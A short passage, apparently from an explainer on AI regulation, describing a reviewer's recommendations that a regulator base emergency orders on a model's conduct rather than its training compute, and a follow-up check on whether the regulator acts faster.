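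The reviewer recommends that the regulator base emergency orders on what a model has done, regardless of how much computing power was used to train it. It also recommends that the legislature protect the regulator from damages claims over emergency orders made in good faith. The regulator accepts the recommendation addressed to it on 14 August, within the 30 days allowed. The following April, the reviewer draws a new sample of warnings. If the regulator still takes six weeks to act on strong evidence, accepting the recommendation has changed very little.
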